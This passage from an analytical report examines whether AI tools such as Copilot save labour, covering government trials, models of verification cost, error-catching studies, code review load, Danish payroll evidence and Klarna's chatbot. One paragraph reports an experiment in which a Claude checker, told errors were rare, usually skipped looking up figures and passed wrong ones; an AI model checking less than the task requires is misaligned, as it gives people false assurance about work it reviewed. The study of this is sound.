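The comparison with non-users also depends heavily on which factors the statistical model adjusts for. The estimated saving was 10 minutes with no adjustment and 11 or 12 after adjusting for grade, job, age, gender and health. It rose to 19 when the researchers also adjusted for interest in AI.

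Correcting for enthusiasm can increase the estimated saving if enthusiasts take longer over the tasks to begin with. Suppose enthusiasts take 45 minutes over a task without Copilot and 26 with it, while other staff take 30 and 11. Copilot saves everyone 19 minutes. But if 80% of users and 20% of non-users are enthusiasts, users average 23 minutes and non-users 33, so comparing the two averages gives a saving of only 10 minutes.

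The department offers this explanation, and it chose its full model before collecting the data, so it did not pick the higher figure afterwards. But it asked people about their interest in AI after they had used Copilot for months. Users who liked the tool may have remembered being keener at the start than they were, which would make the correction unreliable. The published margin of error, 17 to 22 minutes, does not account for this.

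The UK evaluations differ even more on single tasks. For scheduling, respondents to the GDS survey reported a saving of 9 minutes, the Work and Pensions model estimated a saving of 19 minutes, and the Business and Trade diaries showed a loss of about 36 minutes per use. The Department for Business and Trade warns against comparing its results with other departments' because the methods differed.

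Among the Work and Pensions users who reported saving time, 89% said they had spent it on other work, and about 60% had used some of it to improve the quality of what they produced. Microsoft's UK chief executive said that Copilot "turns minutes saved into impact delivered", according to Markson. The department did not measure output, so its evidence for this consists of users' opinions of their own work.

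### The Australian trials

Australia's whole-of-government trial involved about 5,765 licences in 56 agencies. Staff nominated themselves, and 831 people completed the final survey. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) had no comparison group. Its summary gives savings of "up to an hour" for summarising, first drafts and searches, but it later gives "around an hour a day" for the same tasks. Neither figure is a safe basis for a forecast, because the first is a maximum and the second sounds like an average.

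About 64% of managers thought their teams had become more efficient and produced better work. But 61% of managers could not confidently tell which work had involved Copilot, so some may have credited Copilot with improvements that had other causes. Up to 7% of participants said Copilot had made their activities take longer.

The country's Treasury also ran a 14-week trial with 218 staff who had applied to take part. Its evaluators did not measure time saved and had no robust comparison. The Australian Centre for Evaluation's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) instead gives a break-even point. A mid-level official would need to move 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value tasks to cover the cost of the licence.

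This trial did record expectations in advance. According to TechFinitive's *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial isn't treasured by Australian government*, only 6% of the staff had expected Copilot to be of little or no use, but 59% held that view afterwards. The evaluators partly blamed security restrictions and a lack of time for training, and some staff gave up after a disappointing start. The evaluators saw promising signs but no clear evidence that Copilot had improved the quality of the department's work. They recommended an experiment once the product had matured.

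The results of all five evaluations depend on the question and the comparison:

| Evaluation | Comparison group | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| UK cross-government survey | None | 26 minutes a day |
| Business and Trade diaries, as reported | None | About 56 minutes a day |
| Business and Trade diaries, adjusted | None | About 24 minutes a day |
| Work and Pensions, users' own estimates | None | About 37 minutes a day |
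| Work and Pensions, simple comparison | 2,535 non-users | 10 minutes a day, averaged over eight tasks |
| Work and Pensions, full model | 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes a day, averaged over eight tasks |
| Australia, whole of government | None | Up to an hour on some tasks |
| Australian Treasury | None | Not measured |

The 56, 24 and 37 minutes are approximate, because they come from rounded averages and broad ranges.

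### Have departments banked the savings?

At the list price and average pay that Verdict uses, a licence covers its cost if it frees about three minutes a day. Most of the estimates above are well over three minutes, but the savings would help pay for the licence only if they were cashable.

In a 2026 speech, the head of the National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, asked who was making sure that Copilot licences were starting to deliver the gains departments expected from them. He pointed out that software used to be an occasional investment and is now an annual charge on day-to-day budgets (Government Transformation, *NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency*).

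Departments may not have detailed enough accounts to tell whether Copilot made a service slightly cheaper. The Public Accounts Committee's *Government services* (2025) criticises them for concentrating on overall spending without understanding in detail what individual services cost. According to Beyond the Vote, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked GDS in June 2026 to publish a framework for judging the results of digital spending, and asked departments to report against it every year.

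Staffing figures show no obvious sign of the savings either. The National Audit Office's *Effective government workforce planning is key*, published in July 2026, reports that public sector employment has risen to 6.2 million and that staff cost £260 billion. Most of these people never had a Copilot licence, and departments were recruiting for priority services, so the rise does not prove that Copilot saved nothing. But the auditors treat efficiency gains from AI as something departments still have to plan for, and in May 2026 the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra was still describing the government's £45 billion estimate as "potential gains".

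In the Civil Service People Survey, which covers the wider workforce, 27% of staff say AI saves them at least an hour a week, according to Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*. Saving 26 minutes every working day would add up to more than two hours a week. The two results are compatible if the trial gave Copilot to unusually interested people, but the survey is a reason not to multiply 26 minutes by the whole civil service.

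By late 2026, no auditor or parliamentary committee appears to have identified a budget that fell because of Copilot. Departments that have set their own targets for AI expect much less than the trials imply. The Treasury aims for a net saving of about 1.5% from AI and automation by 2028–29, according to Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI*. By comparison, the 26 minutes a day that civil servants reported saving is nearly 6% of a working day. Because the Treasury's target is net of costs and has a deadline, auditors will be able to check it against the department's accounts.

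## What does checking the machine's work cost?

All the work described so far includes some checking. Lawyers test recall after a software-assisted review, a second linguist revises post-edited translations, VA raters look for what a faulty summary sheet has left out, and programmers clean up AI-written code. Verification cost is the time and money that checking takes, whoever bears it. A simple model of one job is enough to work out when this cost cancels the saving.

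### One job with a check

A job takes h minutes by hand. With an AI tool, the worker spends g minutes giving instructions and v minutes checking the result. The output is usable with probability p, and if it isn't, the worker spends r minutes repairing it. The expected time is:

g + v + (1 − p)r

Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand (h), and the machine's output takes 3 minutes to generate (g) and 15 to check (v). If the output fails, the whole job must be done by hand, which takes another 60 minutes (r). If the output is usable 80% of the time (p = 0.8), the job takes an average of 3 + 15 + 12 = 30 minutes, a saving of 50%. Leaving out checking and repair would put the saving at 95%. If p = 0.5, the average rises to 48 minutes and the saving falls to 20%.

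The tool breaks even when the expected time equals h, which happens at:

p = 1 − (h − g − v)/r

In the example this is 0.3. When repair takes as long as the original job, the formula simplifies to (g + v)/h, the share of the original time spent instructing and checking. That share also limits the possible saving, because the job would take 18 minutes even if every output were usable. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 saves another 6 minutes, while halving the checking time saves 7.5.

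OpenAI's paper *GDPval* (2025) uses the same formula. Its tasks took experts an average of 404 minutes by hand, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109, which puts the break-even p at about 28%. The paper counts a draft as usable only if graders preferred it to an expert's work. GPT-4o's drafts met this standard 12.5% of the time, so using it would have taken longer than working by hand, although the model alone was 327 times as fast as a person. Drafts from a later model, o4-mini, met it 29.1% of the time, which was roughly enough to break even. Lijo points out that even a perfect, instant model could make this workflow only 3.7 times as fast unless the review became quicker.

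OpenAI's standard is strict, because a draft can be worse than an expert's and still be good enough. When other experts rated a set of GPT-5 drafts that had lost to an expert's, they judged only about 29% to be bad or catastrophic. If only those needed redoing, p would rise from 39% to 82% and the saving from 11% to 54%. Newer models presumably do better, but the scores in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* compare models with one another and can't be converted into p.

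### Errors that get past the check

The formula assumes that the worker notices every fault. Let s be the share of faulty outputs that the check catches, and c the later cost, in minutes, of each one it misses. The expected total becomes:

g + v + (1 − p)sr + (1 − p)(1 − s)c

The table uses the same job with p = 0.8, and assumes that people working by hand make no errors. (If they do, only the extra errors count.)

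| Check | Minutes until handover | Results with a missed fault | Later cost per fault that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, catches every fault | 30 | 0% | No missed faults |
| 15 minutes, catches 75% | 27 | 5% | 660 minutes |
| 15 minutes, catches 30% | 21.6 | 14% | 274 minutes |
| No check | 3 | 20% | 285 minutes |

A check that misses more faults makes the work appear faster, because nobody spends time repairing the faults it misses. In this example, a check that catches only 30% of faults is never the best choice. It is worth its 15 minutes only if a missed fault wastes more than 310 minutes, and in that case doing the job by hand would take less time overall.

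Lijo makes the same break-even calculation for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and a short guide to prompting took 26 minutes instead of 38, but only 60% reached the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without GPT-4. The tool therefore saved time overall only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes, which seems unlikely once a client has acted on it.

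### What makes a check slow

Checking takes the least human time when a program can test the result, as in the Bun port.

At the other extreme, the checker has to redo the work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI in legal drafting, distinguishes errors in the text from omissions. A lawyer can look up a cited case to see whether it exists, but has to repeat the research to find a precedent that the tool missed. If the check in the example took 57 minutes, the tool would save no time, even with perfect drafts.

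As a tool improves, its remaining errors take longer to find and can become harder to notice. If checking a draft takes 15 minutes, finding each faulty one takes 75 minutes on average when one draft in five is faulty, and 25 hours when one in a hundred is. People also become less likely to notice a fault as faults become rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) calls this the prevalence effect and adds that combining several reviewers' answers does not cure it, because the reviewers all lean towards answering "no".

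Liability affects both how long people spend checking and how much each hour costs. Spirit AeroSystems, for example, paid far more per hour for the second reading of its documents than for the first, because releasing a privileged document could harm its case. A lawyer also remains responsible for a court filing no matter who drafted it.

### Checking everything or a sample

Checking 100 drafts for 15 minutes each takes 25 hours, and checking only 20 takes five hours. But checking 20 can remove only the faults in those 20. If the drafts are alike and their faults are unrelated, a check that is worth doing on one draft is worth doing on all of them. In the model, a check is worth doing when the share of faulty drafts exceeds v/(s(c − r)). For a 15-minute check that catches 75% of faults, when a missed fault takes 600 minutes to deal with later, the threshold is 3.7%.

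A sample can show whether the error rate is above or below that threshold. Lijo applies the standard statistical rule that an auditor needs about 3/q drafts in a row without a fault to establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q. Here, that means an employer has to pay for careful checks of about 80 drafts of the same kind of work before it can safely stop checking.

Sampling works better when faults repeat. If software applies one wrong rule to thousands of claims, checking a few files can reveal it. Staff can also concentrate on suspicious cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for food benefits in the United States. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it was capable of detecting, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their accuracy target. Adding ordinary review of the other cases raised that to 25. With perfect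 flagging, 21 jurisdictions met the target without ordinary review and 27 met it with ordinary review. These results depend on assumed success rates, but they illustrate why ordinary review is useful when the flags are unreliable.

*From Process to Evidence* argues that the sampling used in document review does not suit legal drafting, because recall describes a fixed collection of documents, whereas a lawyer has to answer for each brief. Lawyers do have that duty, and a low average error rate does not excuse a faulty brief. But the objection goes too far, because an audit can still estimate how often a tool's briefs are wrong.

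### Longer queues for code review

Programmers normally review one another's changes before merging them, so their records show what happens when writing code speeds up but reviewing it does not. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

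The company coped partly by having people check a smaller share of the code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The total number of pull requests had tripled, so the number with a comment still rose by roughly two-thirds, but the number without one about quadrupled. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer. This is elapsed time, so some of it may be waiting rather than work.

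He and colleagues found no increase in rounds of review for AI-written code, but Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. Either way, the extra work on each change is modest, and most of the burden comes from the number of changes.

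Reviewers elsewhere report the same pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% found it easier. Similarly, 47% said that reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted had become more common, while 19% said they had become less common. Only about 9% of the developers invited took part, and people with complaints about reviewing may have been more likely to answer.

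### Two surveys of repair work

Outside programming, the most widely quoted figures come from two companies that sell products or services related to the problem. Workday (2026), which makes software for personnel and finance departments, announced in January that nearly 40% of the time AI saves is lost to fixing low-quality output. The full report, *Beyond Productivity*, gives 37%. It draws on a November 2025 survey by Hanover Research of 3,200 people at large and medium-sized companies.

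Respondents estimated how many hours a week AI saved them and how many they spent correcting or rewriting poor AI output from other people. Workday took the midpoints of the ranges they chose and divided the total hours spent on corrections by the total hours saved to get 37%. This figure therefore leaves out the time people spend checking their own AI output, unless they had already deducted it from the hours saved. It also does not account for the time they would have spent fixing colleagues' work if nobody had used AI.

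BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* uses "workslop" to mean AI-generated content that looks good but lacks substance. BetterUp, which sells coaching, surveyed 1,150 American desk workers with Stanford University's Social Media Lab in August and September 2025. About 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took two hours to resolve. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures agree only if the $186 applies to just the 40% of employees who receive workslop.

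According to AB magazine, an accountancy journal, those two hours are only about 20 minutes more than the recipient would have spent if the sender had not used AI. If BetterUp's cost covers the full two hours, as it appears to, AI accounts for about a sixth of it, or $1.5 million a year.

### How often people catch machine errors

Experiments that plant errors in AI output can measure s directly. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes one in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Each error got past 13 to 15 of the doctors, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, epocrates reports. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Their catch rate of 25% to 35% is close to the rate in the third row of the table, where checking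 takes time but is not worth doing.

Experience helps people catch the machine's errors, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

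Not every study finds this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. All four studies without the bias used experts doing work that matched their jobs. This is a good reason to distrust experiments on people with no stake in the task, but the doctors and radiologists were experts doing familiar work and still missed many errors. They were not treating real patients, however, and might have checked more carefully if they had been.

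Incentives and feedback can help people catch a machine's errors. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports experiments in which people solved reasoning problems with a chatbot that sometimes gave confident wrong answers. According to PsyPost, they rejected bad advice 20% of the time, rising to 42% when they received immediate feedback and a 20-cent bonus for correct answers. Few jobs provide such quick feedback.

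Adding an AI-written explanation can make people worse at checking an AI's answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw such an explanation beside the answer trusted the answer more, and caught fewer errors, than people who had only the source document.

### Work passed to other people

A worker who saves time by not checking AI output may leave the checking to a colleague. The 239 software practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues were willing to review an AI-written change if its author had explained it, tested it and would maintain it. Otherwise the reviewer has to do some of that work. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% said it had become more common for authors to be unable to explain their own changes, and 26% said it had become less common. One reviewer described trying to coach an AI agent through the change's human author, who took no responsibility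 for the result.

In open-source projects, the reviewer may be a volunteer with no connection to the code's author. Rahman and colleagues cite a count that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Most of these policies allowed AI-assisted contributions, but 74% required a person to be involved. That requirement shifts part of the checking back to the person who saved time by using the tool.

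Staff sometimes check work that nobody needed. At a large New York health system, software drafted a reply to every patient message, although 80% of the messages received no reply, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Staff used 19.4% of the drafts. For an unanswered message, h is close to zero, so any time spent reading the draft is extra work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that the drafts staff do use can take longer to fix if they contain errors or unnecessary detail.

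Members of the public can also end up doing some of the checking, as people accused of debts did under Robodebt when they had to find old payslips. Suppose a benefits agency saves 30 minutes of staff time per claim, but 5% of claims go wrong and are appealed. Each appeal takes 5 hours of staff time and 10 hours of the claimant's. Averaged over all claims, appeals take 15 minutes of staff time and 30 minutes of claimants' time per claim. The agency still saves 15 minutes per claim, but counting claimants' time turns that into a net loss of 15 minutes.

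### AI as the checker

AI that can do the work may also be able to check it, which would reduce the human time in v. The best workplace evidence comes from He and colleagues, who found that as human review declined, the share of pull requests with an AI review rose from 19% to 84%. Even so, the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers did not seem to need more bug fixes after merging AI-written code. These measures miss many kinds of fault, so they are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but do not prove that the AI reviews were as good as human ones.

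AI checkers can find a large share of planted errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The best system caught more than twice the share that Biro's doctors did, though the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, an AI judge's assessments of answers to surgical patients' questions closely matched physicians' assessments.

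False alarms take human time, and Litvak did not measure them. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), people examined 316 mistakes that an AI checker had reported in published AI papers and confirmed 263, so about one report in six was false. The checker also found only 60% of the mistakes the researchers had planted.

Suppose an AI checker catches 71% of faults in the example job and the worker spends two minutes on false alarms. The job then takes 13.5 minutes, and 5.8% of results contain a missed fault. This is better than a 15-minute human check that catches 75% of faults, unless a missed fault leads to more than about 28 hours of lost time.

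But average catch rates hide large differences between kinds of error. In small experiments for *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers caught every textbook programming bug. For bugs that took knowledge of the business to spot, their catch rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. In one case, the reviewers criticised something else and declared the faulty code correct in all five reviews.

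AI checkers can also check too little when told that errors are rare. Lijo had a Claude model check short financial briefs written by another AI, with a wrong figure planted in 30% of them. When told the true error rate, the checker caught every error. When told the rate was 3%, it usually looked up none of the figures, and 22.5% of the briefs passed with a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. This weakness is easier to avoid than human complacency, since a company can instruct the checker to look up every figure.

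Whether AI review relieves the reviewers is less clear. Among the developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues, 68% said AI had sped up their reviewing and 11% said it had slowed it down. Yet those who used AI for reviews found it no easier to keep up, and were slightly more likely to be struggling. This may be because overloaded reviewers are the first to adopt it. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) links AI involvement to shorter delays in some groups of projects and longer delays in others.

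Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all passages deleted from the papers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in AI judges of clinical notes and tested five kinds of remedy, including different prompts and repeated votes, but none made detection good enough to use. It notes that doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught no more than a third of either. It would therefore make sense for AI to check for errors visible in the text and for people to look for what is missing. People would then have the slowest part of the check, because finding an omission can mean redoing the work.

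## Why do saved minutes rarely become saved labour?

Some tools save time on a task even after subtracting the time spent checking their output. This reduces labour only if people then work fewer hours or the employer employs fewer people. Payroll records can show whether either has happened, and researchers in Denmark have linked these records to workers' reports of their AI use.

### Danish workers and their payroll records

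*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. It covered 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect earliest and most strongly, including software developers, marketing professionals, office clerks and teachers. People who had used a chatbot for work reported saving an average of 3.0% of their hours, ranging from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals.

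The researchers then compared changes in pay and hours among users and non-users in the same occupations, up to December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but this gap existed before ChatGPT and did not grow. Chatbots' estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the margins of error rule out an average change of more than 2%. Even people who reported saving over an hour on each day they used a chatbot had no detectable change in earnings. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not change noticeably either.

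The study would have detected the change if users had turned the whole 3.0% saving into shorter hours, but it cannot rule out a 1.5% fall in hours, which would be half the saving. Payroll records would probably also miss time that salaried employees took off informally, such as longer lunches. The data end before coding agents became widely used.

Humlum and Vestergaard think organisations absorbed the time by rearranging work. Among users who saved time, 85% said they spent some of it on other tasks, 29% on more of the same task, 7% on breaks and 6% on leisure, with multiple answers allowed. Chatbots also created work. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with roughly 17% where employers promoted them. Of the new tasks related to AI, 35% involved reviewing its output or ensuring people used it properly, and 26% involved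 fitting it into existing work. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of chatbots, mostly from monitoring students' use.

The researchers acknowledge that some workers may have overestimated their savings. But 98% of users said chatbots had made no difference to their pay, so they were not claiming every kind of benefit.

Occupation was the only payroll measure that changed. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. People often change occupation for better pay, so this comparison does not establish that chatbots raised anyone's earnings.

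### A third more productive for a sixth of the week

US surveys find larger savings, but these are still a small part of the working week. In November 2024, people who had used generative AI in the previous week estimated how many extra hours they would have needed without it. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) puts the average saving at 5.4% of working hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. It also calculates that workers were 33% more productive in each hour they used AI, in line with several randomised experiments.

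The two percentages are consistent because people used AI for only part of the week. If they were 33% more productive with AI, an hour with it replaced an hour and 20 minutes without it. By the chain formula, they would have needed about six and a half hours of AI use, or 16% of the week, to save 2.2 hours. That share is within the survey's estimate that AI assisted 6% to 25% of users' hours.

The Danish and US averages differ partly because they cover different groups. The US figure covers people who had used AI in the previous week, whereas the Danish one includes anybody who had ever used a chatbot at work. Someone who works eight-hour days and saves 37.5 minutes each day they use a chatbot saves 7.8% of their working time if they use it daily, but only 1.6% if they use it once a week.

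More people now save time with AI, but the average user does not seem to save more. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of US workers who had used AI in the previous week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the time saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of all workers' hours. Dividing the time saved by the share of users gives about 5.7% of hours per user at the start and 5.6% at the end. Early users may still be saving more than before if people who started later use AI less.

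### Where the time goes

A saving of 2.2 hours a week is about 26 minutes a day, usually in several pieces. On paper, 18 people who each save that much free one full-time post. To remove the post, a manager would have to divide one person's whole job among the other 17, who have different skills and are free at different times. Uneven use of AI makes this harder. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that for 40% of job tasks, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but for most of these tasks fewer than half did. These surveys do not show how often managers try and fail to combine the saved time.

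Time saved at one step can also leave a worker waiting for the next. Suppose five analysts write 20 reports a week, and one lawyer can approve no more than 20. If AI halves the writing time, the organisation still issues 20 reports a week. The analysts have spare time, but the employer saves labour only if it cuts their working hours or gives them work that somebody else would have had to do. AI may not help much with such bottlenecks. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, a randomised trial of Microsoft Copilot cited by Humlum and Vestergaard, found that people used the tool mainly for tasks that needed no coordination with others.

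When a task becomes cheaper, people may also want more of it. Post-editing cut translators' time per word by about 40%, so if clients ordered two-thirds more words, translators would work as many hours as before. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's interviews with 58 of its US corporate customers, where AI had raised output more than it had cut jobs. The customers were not a representative sample, and Anthropic sells the tool they use.

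Extra volume could even lengthen the working week. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans in occupations more exposed to AI worked 2.2 hours longer each week. But its data run from 2004 to 2023, mostly before chatbots, and people in these occupations may have worked longer for other reasons.

Some workers use the saved time to do the job better. In the Danish survey, 53% of users said chatbots had improved the quality of their work, with shares ranging from 32% among teachers to 70% among marketing professionals. If a lawyer drafts a brief in half the time and spends the other half looking for precedents, the client may get a better brief, but the hours stay the same, so a firm that charges by the hour would see no difference in its accounts.

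Workers may also keep the time for themselves. The St. Louis Fed points out that workers who finish early without telling their employers can enjoy more leisure at work while measured productivity stays the same. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, a survey of Korean workers, supports this explanation. It found almost no link between time saved and output, and concluded that workers took the gain mainly as leisure during working hours. Few of the Danes said they had done this, perhaps because people prefer not to admit in a survey that they are idle at work. Alternatively, some of the Koreans may have improved their work in ways that output measures miss.

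Many of these uses of time benefit someone, even if the employer's wage bill stays the same. Customers gain from better work and from extra output they want, and employees gain from an easier day. Nobody gains much from time spent waiting for an approval or from an unnecessarily long report. An employer that counts only cashable savings would record zero in every case.

### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, planned for much larger savings. In February 2024 it said that a chatbot it had built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Fortune (2024) reports that in August its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said he hoped to reduce the workforce to about 2,000 in the coming years, from a peak of 5,000. He did not set a deadline.

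By December 2024, Klarna had not hired for a year and its headcount had fallen by 22% to 3,500, mostly through attrition, according to Fortune's *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (2024). In May 2025, Siemiatkowski said that the AI approach had led to "lower quality" and that the company was recruiting people again (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began testing a system of remote agents who would work flexibly, like Uber drivers. McKay reports in *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* that Klarna planned for them to replace its outsourced agents eventually.

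Klarna kept using the chatbot, and by early 2026 it claimed that AI did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. The company probably did save labour, but it had misjudged how many customers the chatbot could serve well.

It is hard to tell how much labour Klarna's chatbot saved because the company outsourced customer service. Many of the 700 agents would have worked for contractors, so replacing them would lower Klarna's payments to those firms without changing its own headcount. The 22% fall in staff covers only Klarna's own employees, and a hiring freeze would have reduced their number whether or not AI could do the work. Neither figure includes the time people spent on customers the chatbot failed to help.

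Contractors may bear many of the cuts elsewhere too. Most of the companies in Anthropic's interviews were hiring less because of AI, and contractors, especially those abroad, were the first to lose work. US employment figures would not include the jobs lost abroad.

Companies in general have cut fewer jobs than they expected. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two surveys by the consultancy McKinsey. In the earlier survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the 2026 survey, 14% said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. The two surveys may have had different respondents, so the comparison cannot show how many individual forecasts were wrong.

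### Fewer new hires

The clearest fall in employment so far is in smaller Danish firms. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, studies firms that first used AI in 2023. It compares each firm's later employment with a projection from its 2021–22 trend. Relative to firms that reported no AI use, the adopters' employment was about 6% below trend after two years and 11% below it by late 2025.

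The adopters hired fewer people but did not dismiss more, and wages did not change. Employment in occupations exposed to AI was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. The whole decline came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff. Total employment at large adopters stayed on trend, although they moved some of it out of the exposed occupations.

A gap of 11% is much larger than the time savings that Danish workers reported a year earlier. Firms may have saved more than their employees realised, or they may have hired less because they expected savings. A change of strategy could also have led a firm both to adopt AI and to hire less. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap, and about half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable. The trend is another weakness, because a firm that grew unusually fast in 2021–22 would fall below it once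 growth returned to normal, and this may have happened more often among adopters.

The difference between small and large firms is surprising if scattered minutes are the main obstacle, because a large firm has more saved minutes to combine. Small firms may find it easier to share out the work when someone leaves.

These results seem to conflict with Humlum and Vestergaard's. The extra year of data explains only part of the difference, since the central bank's researchers already found a 6% gap after two years. The two teams also defined adoption differently. The bank used firms' own reports of when they started using AI, while Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers in late 2024 whether their employer encouraged chatbots. Because Humlum and Vestergaard sampled workers, large workplaces probably count for more in their results, and the bank found no overall decline in large firms.

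Denmark's total employment has not clearly changed. Signe Krogstrup, one of the central bank's governors, thinks that people whom firms using AI might have hired have found jobs elsewhere (Xinhua, *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI*, 2026). If so, those firms have saved labour without any saving across Denmark as a whole.

In the United States, employment has fallen most among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records up to September 2025 and found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady. They measured whether AI could affect an occupation, not whether each employer used it. The difference matters because Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines among young Danes that were not explained by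 cuts at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. They estimated that this encouragement could account for at most 0.14 points of a fall of about 0.6 percentage points in young workers' share of employment in the exposed occupations.

National figures are mixed. An October 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In November, Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reported that output per worker was rising fast in a few US industries that use AI heavily, while their payrolls shrank. These findings can both be true if those industries are a small part of the economy. The article also cites research by the bank Goldman Sachs suggesting that wider job losses tend not to come until a recession.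 When sales fall, employers have a stronger reason to use the time saved to cut jobs.

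## Which errors recur in the projections, and can they be corrected?

Only six of the 17 projections of labour savings in the table allow a direct comparison with what happened.

| Projection | Who and when | What was measured | Outcome | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation in use within three to five years | Leon Dostert, 1954 | Whether it worked without human help | Not by 1966 | Partly: a date but no hours |
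| 80% fewer hours of document review | Equivio, 2009 | First-reading hours in the Lawson case, against reading everything | 76% fewer | No: different documents, and nobody planned to read them all |
| A$4.8 billion in savings from Robodebt | Australian government, from 2015 | Money saved and spent | A$406 million saved, A$971 million spent | Yes, for money but not labour |
| 34 fewer posts by March 2017 | Fukoku Mutual, around the start of 2017 | Nothing published | Unknown | No outcome |
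| $150,000–300,000 for contract reviewers | Spirit AeroSystems, October 2019 | The bill | About $215,000 | Yes |
| $40,000–60,000 for law firms to direct and check the review | Spirit AeroSystems, October 2019 | The bill | About $226,000 | Yes |
| Less administrative work on each claim | US Department of Veterans Affairs, 2021–22 | Days to process a claim | 141 days, then 81 | No: no figure in the forecast, and days are not hours |
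| 55.8% less time to write a small web server | Peng and colleagues, 2023 | Pull requests per week at three companies | 26% more | No: different work and a different measure |
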